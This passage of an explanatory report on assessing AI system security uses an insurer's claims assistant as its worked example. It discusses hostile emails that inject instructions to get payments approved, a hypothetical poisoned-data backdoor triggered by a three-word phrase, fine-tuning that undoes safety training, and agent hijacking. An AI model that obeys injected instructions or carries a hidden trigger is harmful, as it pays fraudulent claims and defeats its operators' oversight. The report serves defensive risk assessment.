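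Small changes can also add up. If each of ten edits raised the success rate of hostile emails by 0.4 percentage points, the rate would go from 2% to 6%, although a test of 200 emails could not reliably detect any single step. CERRE suggests that regulators consider periodically checking whether a series of minor updates has become a substantial modification, though it notes that this would add work. The insurer can get part of the benefit with little effort by comparing each test result with the last full assessment as well as with last week's result.

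A change to one component can also weaken another that hasn't changed. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to score patients' risk before surgery, and a second system uses the score to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system's thresholds were set for the old scores, so it may perform worse.

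The insurer's fraud-score check has the same kind of dependency. If a retrained classifier gave lower scores, the server might refuse only seven in ten of the false claims that hostile emails support, instead of the nine in ten the insurer assumed. The average cost of a successful email would rise from 11,100 to 15,300 euros. At one success a year, this would be just over the 15,000 euros the insurer tolerates, even with the language model, the emails and the server unchanged.

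### Evidence that small changes alter security

The best-known early warning is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples was enough to undo much of its safety training. Harmless data could also weaken that training, though less. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, but companies still fine-tune models.

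More recent experiments show that changes outside the model can matter just as much. In the STRIDE-AI experiment, two small fixes to how the chatbot received text, including labels around emails, stopped most of the attacks. A programmer who later removed those labels to tidy the code might well undo most of that improvement without changing the model.

*BrowseSafe++* shows why passing the old tests is not enough after a model change. A company that moved from Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.5 and reran only its old, fixed attacks would have recorded an improvement, even though GPT-5.5 was weaker against attackers who revised their attempts. The two models come from different suppliers, so the comparison doesn't show how often an ordinary update to one model makes security worse.

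### The Tessa chatbot

In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association took down a chatbot called Tessa because it was giving dieting advice to people with eating disorders. Tessa's developers had written all of its answers in advance because, as one of them explained in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2023), they knew AI "isn't ready for this population".

The people involved disagree about what happened next. Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, the company that ran the chatbot, told NPR that Cass had changed Tessa in 2022 as part of a "systems upgrade". The upgrade included a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, and Rauws said NEDA's contract covered it. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, replied that nobody had told NEDA about the changes and that it would not have approved them. In a statement printed with Cheddar News' *How Chatbots Are Replacing Humans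 on Eating Disorder Help Line*, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming". In Scripps News' *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns harmful*, the developer Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft guessed that the cause was either a fault or a newly enabled feature that worked like ChatGPT.

NCSC-IE attributes the incident to insufficient testing and risk assessment after the update, which seems right but incomplete. If Thompson's account is correct, NEDA did not know about the update and so could not have tested it. If Rauws's is correct, NEDA's contract allowed the change, but NEDA did not recognise how much it would alter the chatbot. A requirement to describe each change and get a named person's approval would have helped in both cases.

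Nobody attacked Tessa, so this was not a security failure in the usual sense, but the upgrade would still have been material for security. An attacker can manipulate a chatbot into producing new text if it generates its answers, but not if it only chooses among prewritten ones.

### Triggers outside the system

An assessment can also go out of date when the system stays the same. In CAISI's tests of agent hijacking, for example, newly developed attacks worked far better than old ones against the same model. ETSI gives new threats as a reason to update staff training, but for threat models it recommends only "regular reviews and updates". An insurer that reviewed its threat model every January could be exposed for eleven months to a technique published in February.

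Megas and colleagues point out that new jailbreaks and prompt injection techniques are more likely to appear in AI research papers than in the usual sources of security news. They also recommend OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as sources. The insurer doesn't need to reopen its assessment for every paper. If a technique works against agents that read email, the insurer can add it to the test set and see whether the result changes.

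Attackers can also get better tools. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. That distinction helps an assessor decide what to reopen. If attackers get similar models, flaws that are already public become more dangerous, so the insurer has to patch its application server faster. The finding has little bearing on whether a customer's email can fool the assistant.

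For the stolen payment credential, the insurer had assumed that one in ten thieves could also break into the application server. If better tools raised that to three in ten, the expected loss would rise from 2,400 to 7,200 euros a year. This is still within the insurer's tolerance, so it would update the estimate and keep its decision.

Expected loss also grows in proportion to the number of attacks, so the insurer should keep counting hostile emails and set in advance the count that triggers a review.

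### A partial reassessment

Most material updates affect only part of a system. The EU's guide to its product rules, the Blue Guide, accepts that after a substantial modification manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect, as CERRE explains. The same principle works for a security assessment. Suppose the supplier announces a new version of the language model and offers the insurer a preview:

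1. The insurer records the change, including the old and new version names, the date, the reason and the person responsible.
2. It traces the affected assets through the connections in its inventory. The language model reads the system prompt, emails, index and memory, and it uses the assistant's permissions, so all of these are affected. The handlers' accounts are not.
3. It reopens the threats that touch those assets, such as hostile emails, leaked records and the model's own mistakes. The stolen credential can stay closed, because a thief who has it doesn't need the model.
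4. It reruns the same 200 hostile emails, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success. It then adds new attacks designed for the new version. If possible, it tries these on the old version too, because otherwise it can't tell whether the update created a weakness or the weakness was always there.
5. It compares the results with those for the previous version and with the last full assessment.
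6. The head of claims, who accepted the original risk, decides whether to release the new version, restrict what it can do or roll back to the old one.

The third step requires judgement because the effects of retraining a model are hard to trace. If the assessor is unsure whether a model change affects a threat, it is safer to reassess that threat.

### Could it be chance?

In the last full assessment, 4 of the 200 emails made the model request an approval. With the new version, 12 do. The test counts a request even if the server then refuses it.

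If the update had made no difference, the 16 successes would have been equally likely to fall in either batch of 200. The chance that at least 12 of them would fall in the second batch is

Σ C(200, *k*) × C(200, 16 − *k*) ÷ C(400, 16), for *k* from 12 to 16

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This comes to about 3.5%. The chance of such an uneven split in either direction is about 7%. So chance is an unlikely explanation but not an absurd one, and a company that applied the common 5% threshold could reach either conclusion depending on which question it asked.

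The insurer sent the same emails both times, so it can learn more by comparing the two results for each email. Suppose the four that worked before still work and eight others now work too. All eight changes are for the worse. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of that would be 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If instead the original four stopped working and 12 others started, the chance of at least 12 of the 16 changes being for the worse would be about 3.8%. Both calculations treat the emails as independent tests, so they overstate the evidence if many emails are variations on one design.

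The insurer doesn't need to be certain before it acts. Staying on the old version for another month while it runs more tests would probably cost little, whereas releasing a weaker version could be expensive. At a 6% success rate, the chance that at least one of 50 hostile emails works in a year is

1 − 0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

compared with 64% before. The expected number of successes rises from one to three, and the expected loss from 30,000 to 90,000 euros a year. These figures leave out the server's fraud-score check. With the check, the expected loss rises from 11,100 to 33,300 euros, more than twice what the insurer tolerates.

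The head of claims therefore shouldn't release the new version as it is. A filter would reduce the expected loss to 6,660 euros if it blocked 80% of the successful emails, but only to 23,310 euros if it blocked 30%, and the insurer doesn't yet know how effective a filter would be. If the supplier still offers the old version, rolling back to it is the better choice until the insurer has tested a filter.

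Rolling back can take more than restoring the old model. ETSI recommends that system operators be able to restore a "known good state". If the new model has already been running, it may have written false statements to the conversation memory, which the old model would then read. The insurer therefore needs dated copies of the memory, index and system prompt used with each version of the model.

### A higher payment limit

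Suppose the insurer wants to raise the assistant's payment limit from 500 to 2,000 euros. This increases the impact of a successful hostile email, which could then cost up to 31,500 euros, 1,500 more than before. The insurer doesn't need to rerun the 200 tests, because the limit doesn't change how the model responds to such an email.

| Situation | Success rate | Chance of a success in a year | Expected yearly loss without the fraud-score check | With the check |
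|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last assessment | 2% | 64% | 30,000 euros | 11,100 euros |
| New model | 6% | 95% | 90,000 euros | 33,300 euros |
| Higher limit | 2% | 64% | 31,500 euros | 11,250 euros |
| New model and higher limit | 6% | 95% | 94,500 euros | 33,750 euros |

The higher limit hardly changes the risk from hostile emails, because most of the cost there comes from investigating and correcting records. But the limit also affects the payment system, so the assessor has to reassess the stolen-credential scenario too. If a thief could send approvals four times as large, the cost of false payments and corrections could grow from 600,000 euros to as much as 2.4 million, and the total loss to as much as 2.6 million. At a yearly probability of 0.3%, the expected annual loss would rise from 2,400 to 7,800 euros. A daily cap enforced by the payment system would prevent much of this increase.

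Keeping the likelihood unchanged is also an assumption. A higher limit may attract more fraudsters, so the insurer should check whether the number of hostile emails rises after it announces the change. Errors the model makes without being attacked will also cost more, because the assistant will now decide larger claims that used to go to a handler.

### Is this affordable?

Companies change AI systems all the time, and a full assessment takes weeks. CERRE warns in a paper that if regulators read "substantial modification" too broadly, companies may avoid improving their systems for fear of new compliance work. CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series that included the paper, and large technology companies would benefit from a narrow reading. The argument is still good, and it is stronger for security, because a company that wants to avoid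 reassessment may also delay patches.

Suppose the insurer makes 100 changes a year and a full reassessment takes 80 hours. At 40 euros an hour, reassessing everything each time would cost 320,000 euros, far more than the expected loss from both threats before any controls. It could instead match the work to the change:

| Kind of change | Response | Changes a year | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|---|
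| Wording of the system prompt, small software fixes | Automated tests, and somebody reads the result | 80 | 0.25 |
| New model version, tool, data source, permission or user group | Partial reassessment | 17 | 8 |
| New purpose or redesign, and a yearly review | Full reassessment | 3 | 80 |

This takes 396 hours and costs about 16,000 euros a year. Catching one update like the supplier's would save 22,200 euros over a year, so the arrangement could pay for itself, though not in a year when nothing goes wrong.

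Automated tests can also reveal changes that nobody announced. The insurer could send its 200 hostile emails every week and raise an alarm if nine or more succeed. If the true success rate stayed at 2% and the results varied independently, it would get about one false alarm a year. If the rate rose to 6%, each weekly test would have about an 85% chance of triggering the alarm. But these tests contain only attacks that the insurer already knows, so somebody has to keep adding new ones.

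Tiers tempt teams to describe every change as small. A team with a deadline for releasing a new tool shouldn't decide how much testing the tool needs. The insurer can have the security team make that decision and check a few of the changes classed as minor each quarter.

Urgent security patches need an exception, because waiting for a full set of tests would leave a known flaw open. The insurer could install the patch at once and send all payments to handlers until the tests are finished. Handling about 55 small claims a day at three minutes each would take less than three hours.

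## Where existing frameworks fall short

None of the frameworks the insurer used fully covered its claims assistant. The insurer had to add the system prompt to its asset list from its own knowledge, and it chose controls for the assistant without NIST's overlay for agents, which does not exist yet. Critics of frameworks often treat several faults as one, but separating them helps because each has a different remedy.

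| Fault | How it would show up at the insurer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The framework omits threats | Nobody lists hostile emails as a threat | Check the finished list against a catalogue |
| It names threats or goals without a usable method | Staff know they must manage hostile emails, but not how to rate them | Add a procedure, such as a test with a fixed definition of success |
| Two assessors would get different results | One rates the emails low and the other high | Define the ratings in numbers and record the evidence |
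| It goes out of date | The test set contains only last year's attacks | Date every list and set a review |

### Omitted threats

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) tried to measure the gaps in three well-known documents: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

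In a study that ran from May 2023 to May 2024, five researchers read the documents line by line, looking for "security concerns", meaning any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They gave each concern a root cause, a probability from 1 to 5 and a severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts then spent about an hour each checking some of the concerns, and the researchers kept a concern if at least three of the experts accepted it. The final list contained 136 concerns.

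According to the abstract, NIST fails to address 69% of identified risks, and 80% of the high-risk concerns in the ICO toolkit remain unresolved. However, the researchers calculated these percentages by dividing the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns, so a document with a single concern would score 100% if that concern was rated high. They did not list the risks that each document handles well, so the percentages can't show what share of risks it misses.

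The percentages also don't match the study's own counts:

| Document | Concerns | High or extremely high | Share according to these counts | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

Madhavan and colleagues may have used different cut-offs for the percentages. They give a third figure for NIST, 56%, in their discussion, and one of their tables swaps the counts for NIST and ALTAI. If the counts are right, the three documents are nearly equal, and the ICO toolkit is no worse than the others.

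The average share of total risk per root cause depends only on the number of causes. The shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by that number. The researchers sorted ALTAI's concerns into three causes and those of each of the other two documents into four, which gives averages of 0.33 and 0.25. This difference does not support their interpretation that ALTAI's weaknesses are more concentrated.

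The other score, the "attack vector potential index", is supposed to measure exposure to attack. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines it using each cause's share of the concerns and its share of the risk. ALTAI's 28 concerns divide into 19, 5 and 4. If all of them carried equal risk, multiplying the two shares for each cause and adding the results would give

(19² + 5² + 4²) ÷ 28² ≈ 0.51

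which is the published figure. The same calculation gives the published 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO. So the index seems to measure how far the concerns share a single cause. A document with one minor concern would get the worst possible score, 1.

The individual concerns are more useful than the scores. For example, the ICO toolkit suggests mapping data flows but does not require it, and the insurer's data flow diagram revealed a credential that its inventory had missed. NIST leaves "acceptable limits" undefined, so two companies could set very different ones. Other concerns have little to do with security, such as the complaint that "easy to understand" is a subjective standard for information given to the public. The experts also corrected some findings. The researchers had called the ICO's advice to consult a data protection officer unenforceable, until the experts pointed out that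 a company can document the consultation.

It is also doubtful whether these documents should be judged as security catalogues. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that security and resilience together make up one of the AI RMF's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The others include fairness, privacy and transparency. For security, the AI RMF refers readers to NIST's cybersecurity guidance. Madhavan and colleagues accept that the three frameworks may serve their original purposes well, but object that many organisations use them as security guides.

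That complaint is reasonable, because organisations have other reasons to adopt such a framework and may assume it covers security too. Colorado's original AI Act, for instance, recognised the AI RMF as a basis for a legal defence, until the state replaced the law in 2026. But the remedy is to use the AI RMF alongside a threat catalogue, because rewriting it as one would make it less suited to its purpose.

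A fair way to test whether a method omits threats is to count how many it finds from an independent list. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did this for three AI threat modelling methods, using OWASP's list. Nine entries applied to the system they studied, and no method found more than four of them. This is better evidence of omission than the audit of the governance documents, though it comes from a single system.

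A gap study like this audit can also become outdated quickly. In July 2024, two months after the audit ended, NIST published a generative AI companion to the AI RMF that covers twelve risk areas and suggests more than 200 actions.

### Goals without a method

NIST's general cybersecurity framework lists 106 outcomes for organisations to achieve. In the draft Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues propose a priority for each outcome in each of three focus areas, *Secure* (protecting AI systems), *Defend* (using AI for cyber defence) and *Thwart* (resisting attackers who use AI). Priority 1 is the most urgent, 2 is the next most urgent, and 3 is "foundational", which is less urgent but still important. The priorities don't reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve.

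The table gives four of the outcomes on governance, in simplified wording.

| Outcome | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand legal and contractual requirements (GV.OC-03) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Understand and communicate what outsiders depend on the organisation for (GV.OC-04) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Set and maintain a risk tolerance (GV.RM-02) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Make cybersecurity part of company-wide risk management (GV.RM-03) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

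Beside each priority, Megas and colleagues add either advice or the sentence "Standard cybersecurity practices apply". The sentence is common, appearing four times under Secure and seven times under Thwart in the first eight rows of the profile. It also appears in some of the rows on asset inventories.

The verdict is often correct, and it saves work. An insurer that already reports security risks to its board, for example, doesn't need a second procedure for its chatbot. But the verdict doesn't help a company with a weak security programme, because the profile relies on the programme already in place. The reasoning is also sometimes missing. NIST promises a rationale for every priority of 1 or 2, but one outcome about understanding stakeholders' expectations has a priority of 2 under Thwart and only the standard sentence beside it.

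Even specific advice usually states a goal without explaining how to reach it. For risk tolerance, the advice under Secure is to include AI-specific risks in the organisation's formal statements and update them regularly. The insurer has done this by setting its tolerance at an expected loss of 15,000 euros a year from any one threat. Nothing in the risk tolerance row would have helped it choose that figure or work out whether the expected loss from hostile emails exceeds it.

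Attendees at NIST's January 2026 workshop on the draft noticed the same difficulty. According to NIST's account, they wanted resources for implementation and for managing risk across a company, especially for smaller organisations. They also asked for use cases and more examples involving agents, and reported trouble testing AI systems. They thought the profile was on track to provide a consistent taxonomy that people in different industries could share. The official report, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026), lists the need for that taxonomy and ideas for specific, risk-based guidance among its main themes.

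But participants also asked NIST not to make the guidelines too specific, because detailed guidance would soon stop being useful. NIST can satisfy both requests only by keeping the outcomes general and explaining in separate documents how to achieve them for particular kinds of system. It intends its control overlays to do this. Until the overlay on agents appears, the profile gives the insurer no method for the part of its system that can pay out money.

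*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues more broadly that an organisation can comply fully with the AI RMF and still not know whether a system is safe enough for a hospital or a power grid. Aviation regulators, by comparison, issue airworthiness certificates. The comparison is useful but a little unfair, because NIST deliberately leaves the decision to each organisation, and a regulator could hardly certify an assistant without knowing what it may do.

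There is also a case for frameworks that prescribe a process rather than a result. Schneier on Security's *On AI Security* recommends a report arguing that benchmarks don't measure security, because security is a property of a whole system. Software engineers faced this problem earlier, and over 30 years they moved from attacking finished programs to analysing code and designs, and then to standards that describe good working practices. If that history is a guide, requiring companies to keep a diagram, test each release and record who accepts the risk may be more useful than any score. But a company can follow every step badly, so it needs tests as well. The insurer's 200 hostile emails can show whether a new version of the assistant obeys more of them than the old one, although they don't measure the assistant's security.

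### Different assessors, different answers

If two competent people assess the same system with the same framework and reach opposite conclusions, the result reflects the assessor more than the system. Megas and colleagues admit that choosing the profile's priorities was "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expertise. Huang and colleagues similarly criticize older methods that score confidentiality, integrity and availability separately and then combine the scores, because the result depends on weights that experts choose.

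Madhavan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that allows for chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The researchers' agreement scores were high, between 0.84 and 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and guessing gives about 0. But the scores measure only agreement on whether a passage in a document raises a security concern. They don't cover how serious the concern is, which the researchers settled by discussion. They also don't show that the same people would agree about a working AI system, where they would have to interpret configurations, logs and test results as well as text.

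Agreement seems to be harder to reach when assessors look at systems. When Huang and colleagues tested their rule-based framework, two assessors gave identical scores to 18 of 30 items, so they disagreed on 40%. If the four possible scores were equally common, chance alone would produce disagreement 75% of the time, and alpha would be

1 − 0.40 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.47

This measure is somewhat harsh because it treats a score of 2 against 3 as a complete disagreement. The result still suggests that fixed rules for combining scores don't remove the judgement that goes into the scores.

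A more direct test would be to give several assessors the same system, documents and number of hours, and check whether they rank the same threats highest. The comparison should cover their evidence as well as their ratings, since two assessors might both give hostile emails a high rating, one because of a test result and the other because of a news story.

Some disagreement between organisations is legitimate. Megas and colleagues expect organisations to change the proposed priorities to suit their own circumstances, and a small insurer has good reason to worry more than a large one about a single loss of 800,000 euros. Such circumstances do not explain why two assessors at the same company disagree. Reproducibility is also not enough, since two assessors can agree and both be wrong.

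*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), suggests writing measurable requirements. It warns that teams within one company will interpret an ambiguous standard differently. A requirement to "adequately protect" a model's weights is ambiguous in this way, whereas an assessor can check one that specifies encryption, access controls and a separate network. A monitoring standard could likewise specify how quickly staff must detect an attack and how many false alarms are acceptable.

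The insurer can check for this problem with little effort by having two assessors each rate the same ten threats and write down their reasons before the group meets. If they disagree about a fact, such as whether the payment system enforces the 500-euro limit, somebody can look it up. If they disagree about how many people will attempt fraud, checking won't settle it, and the register should include both estimates.

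### Going out of date

NIST published the draft Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and received more than 1,400 comments, including those from the workshop. It held three online working sessions in April and May 2026 and published the workshop report in August. As of November 2026, NIST was still reviewing the comments and had not issued another draft, so a company that adopts the current one can expect the next version to differ.

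NIST is also revising the AI RMF. On 9 November 2026, it released a draft of its new attack taxonomy (NIST, 2026), which focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. Comments close on 18 December. An insurer that based its threat list on the 2025 edition will need to compare that edition with the draft.

Gekker and colleagues think organisations have less and less time to adapt between advances in AI. They want standards bodies to review their requirements regularly. They also want standards to explain how to handle threats that no current requirement covers, because the alternative is "rigid compliance checklists that become obsolete". More than 20 experts helped set the agenda. Fourteen of them scored possible priorities at a workshop, and seven more assessed how hard each would be to carry out. AI security standards came seventh for cost-effectiveness but did not make the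 top ten for importance.

Some of the contributors would profit from the recommendations. Three work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies, and another co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing agents. They disclose this in detail, and RAND asked its reviewers to look for bias. The argument about checklists doesn't depend on trusting the contributors, because CAISI's tests of agent hijacking had already shown that relying on a list of old attacks can be badly misleading.

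Well-chosen outcomes stay useful longer than lists of attacks. NIST's 2012 definitions of threat and risk still work for language models, and knowing which services depend on AI will remain useful however the models change. But a rule about removing invisible text from emails may be pointless in two years if attackers have switched to using photographs.

The drawback of this durability is vagueness, which brings back the problem of goals without a method. A framework can reduce this conflict by keeping outcomes in a main document that rarely changes and putting attacks, tests and examples in a dated annex that changes often. Workshop participants asked for a workbook and a machine-readable version of the profile, and either would make such an annex easier to maintain. MITRE already updates ATLAS every month, so the insurer could use the profile for outcomes and ATLAS for current attacks.

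But outcomes can become outdated too, if they assume who might cause harm. The outcome "outsiders cannot reach the payment system" became incomplete when the insurer gave a language model permission to approve payments, because the model can make a bad payment without any outsider. Gekker and colleagues consider a more extreme case, in which an AI system attacks the computers it runs on, and their experts ranked threat modelling for this case fifth for cost-effectiveness. An outcome that describes only the asset, such as "the payment system pays no claim that has failed the fraud check", is less likely to become outdated because it applies equally to a thief, a fraudster's email and a model acting on its own.

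### What a customer cannot see

The insurer can follow a framework for assessing its supplier's security, but the framework can't give it access to the supplier's buildings, staff records or training data. Participants at the NIST workshop raised the lack of visibility into how AI systems are trained as one concern, and suggested cryptographic signatures, certification and AI bills of materials.

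Signatures and bills of materials help little with a hosted model, because the insurer has no model file to check and must take the bill of materials mostly on trust. Even a valid signature wouldn't show what the model learned.

The insurer can find common weaknesses by testing the model from outside, but this fails for rare ones. Suppose somebody poisoned the training data so that the model approves any claim containing one exact three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000³, or a trillion, such phrases, so a million test emails that each tried a different phrase would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the right one. Outside tests also cannot show whether the supplier's staff can read the insurer's prompts.

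| What the insurer wants to know | What it can do itself | Who could confirm the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model obey hostile emails? | Test it | The insurer, for the attacks it tries |
| Does the model contain a hidden trigger? | Very little | Nobody with certainty, though the supplier can check its training data |
| Who can read the stored conversations? | Ask, and put limits in the contract | An auditor with access to the supplier's systems |
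| Which model version approved a given claim? | Record the version name the supplier reports | The supplier, from its own logs |

An independent auditor could inspect the supplier once on behalf of all its customers, which would cost far less than a thousand separate inspections. The supplier might also reveal more to one auditor under a confidentiality agreement than to a thousand companies. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked developing audit protocols for AI companies and systems seventh in importance. This is one of the recommendations that could bring Irregular business, but the reasoning seems sound. However, an audit describes the supplier only on the day of the visit, and the supplier may replace the model a week later.

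The missing information matters most after an incident. NIST, which is planning work on AI incident response, says responders need to see into deployed systems, obtain useful evidence and know which company is responsible for what, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Suppose the insurer finds a suspicious approval. It has records of the claim and the emails, but the supplier may have the only record of which filters ran and what they blocked. So the contract should specify which records the supplier must keep, for how long, and how quickly it must hand them over.

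The insurer can't remove the remaining uncertainty, which is another reason to keep the fraud-score check outside the model.

### Harm that nobody intended

Threat modelling starts by asking who might attack. Khlaaf argues that this is the wrong place to start if the main worry is harm that the system itself causes, since a system can meet its specification and still do harm. In Khlaaf's example, a self-driving car has to move into the correct lane before a turn. Engineers need a separate safety requirement that it not cross into a lane if this would force another driver to brake or swerve sharply. For the insurer, the specification might be to settle small claims quickly, and the safety requirement might be that a person must read a claim before payment is refused on suspicion of fraud.

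Other safety methods don't transfer easily to AI either. Engineers can measure how often a physical component wears out and use that rate to predict failures. Khlaaf points out that software fails because of its design, so the same conditions tend to produce the same failure. A trained model is even harder to assess, because its design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

Khlaaf therefore proposes borrowing the *operational design domain* from self-driving cars, which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf adapts the idea to AI in general, with categories such as the application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could occur and the assets at risk. An assessor asks what could go wrong in each category.

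For the claims assistant, the domain might be household claims of up to 500 euros, in the languages the insurer has tested, from one country and at normal volumes. A flood would fall outside it. Suppose the fraud classifier normally flags 2% of honest claims, but flags 20% after a flood because the claims look unlike its training data. If 1,000 honest customers claim that week, the insurer would treat 200 of them as possible fraudsters instead of 20. Going through the STRIDE categories would not lead an assessor to consider this failure.

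The insurer can turn part of its written domain into a rule. If claims from one district rise to five times their usual number, the server could send them all to handlers, who would decide without the fraud score. At three minutes each, 1,000 claims would take 50 hours and cost 2,000 euros. The rule would also make it harder for a fraud ring to push through a sudden wave of false claims. But somebody has to think of floods before writing the rule, and a domain that leaves out an important condition makes the system seem safer than it is, just as an incomplete threat list does.

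Khlaaf's criticism applies more to attacker-centred methods than to security risk assessment as a whole, since NIST's 2012 guide already covers accidents. Gekker and colleagues also want AI security standards to cover both accidents and attacks. In practice, the two kinds of harm are often covered in separate documents. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering a Part A of its incident-response guidance for cybersecurity incidents and a Part B for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

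The division makes sense for repairs, because retraining a classifier after a flood is different work from finding an intruder. It is less practical in the first hours, when responders may not yet know which kind of incident they have. Both parts should therefore begin with the same steps: stopping the payments, saving the records and finding out which other claims the assistant approved.
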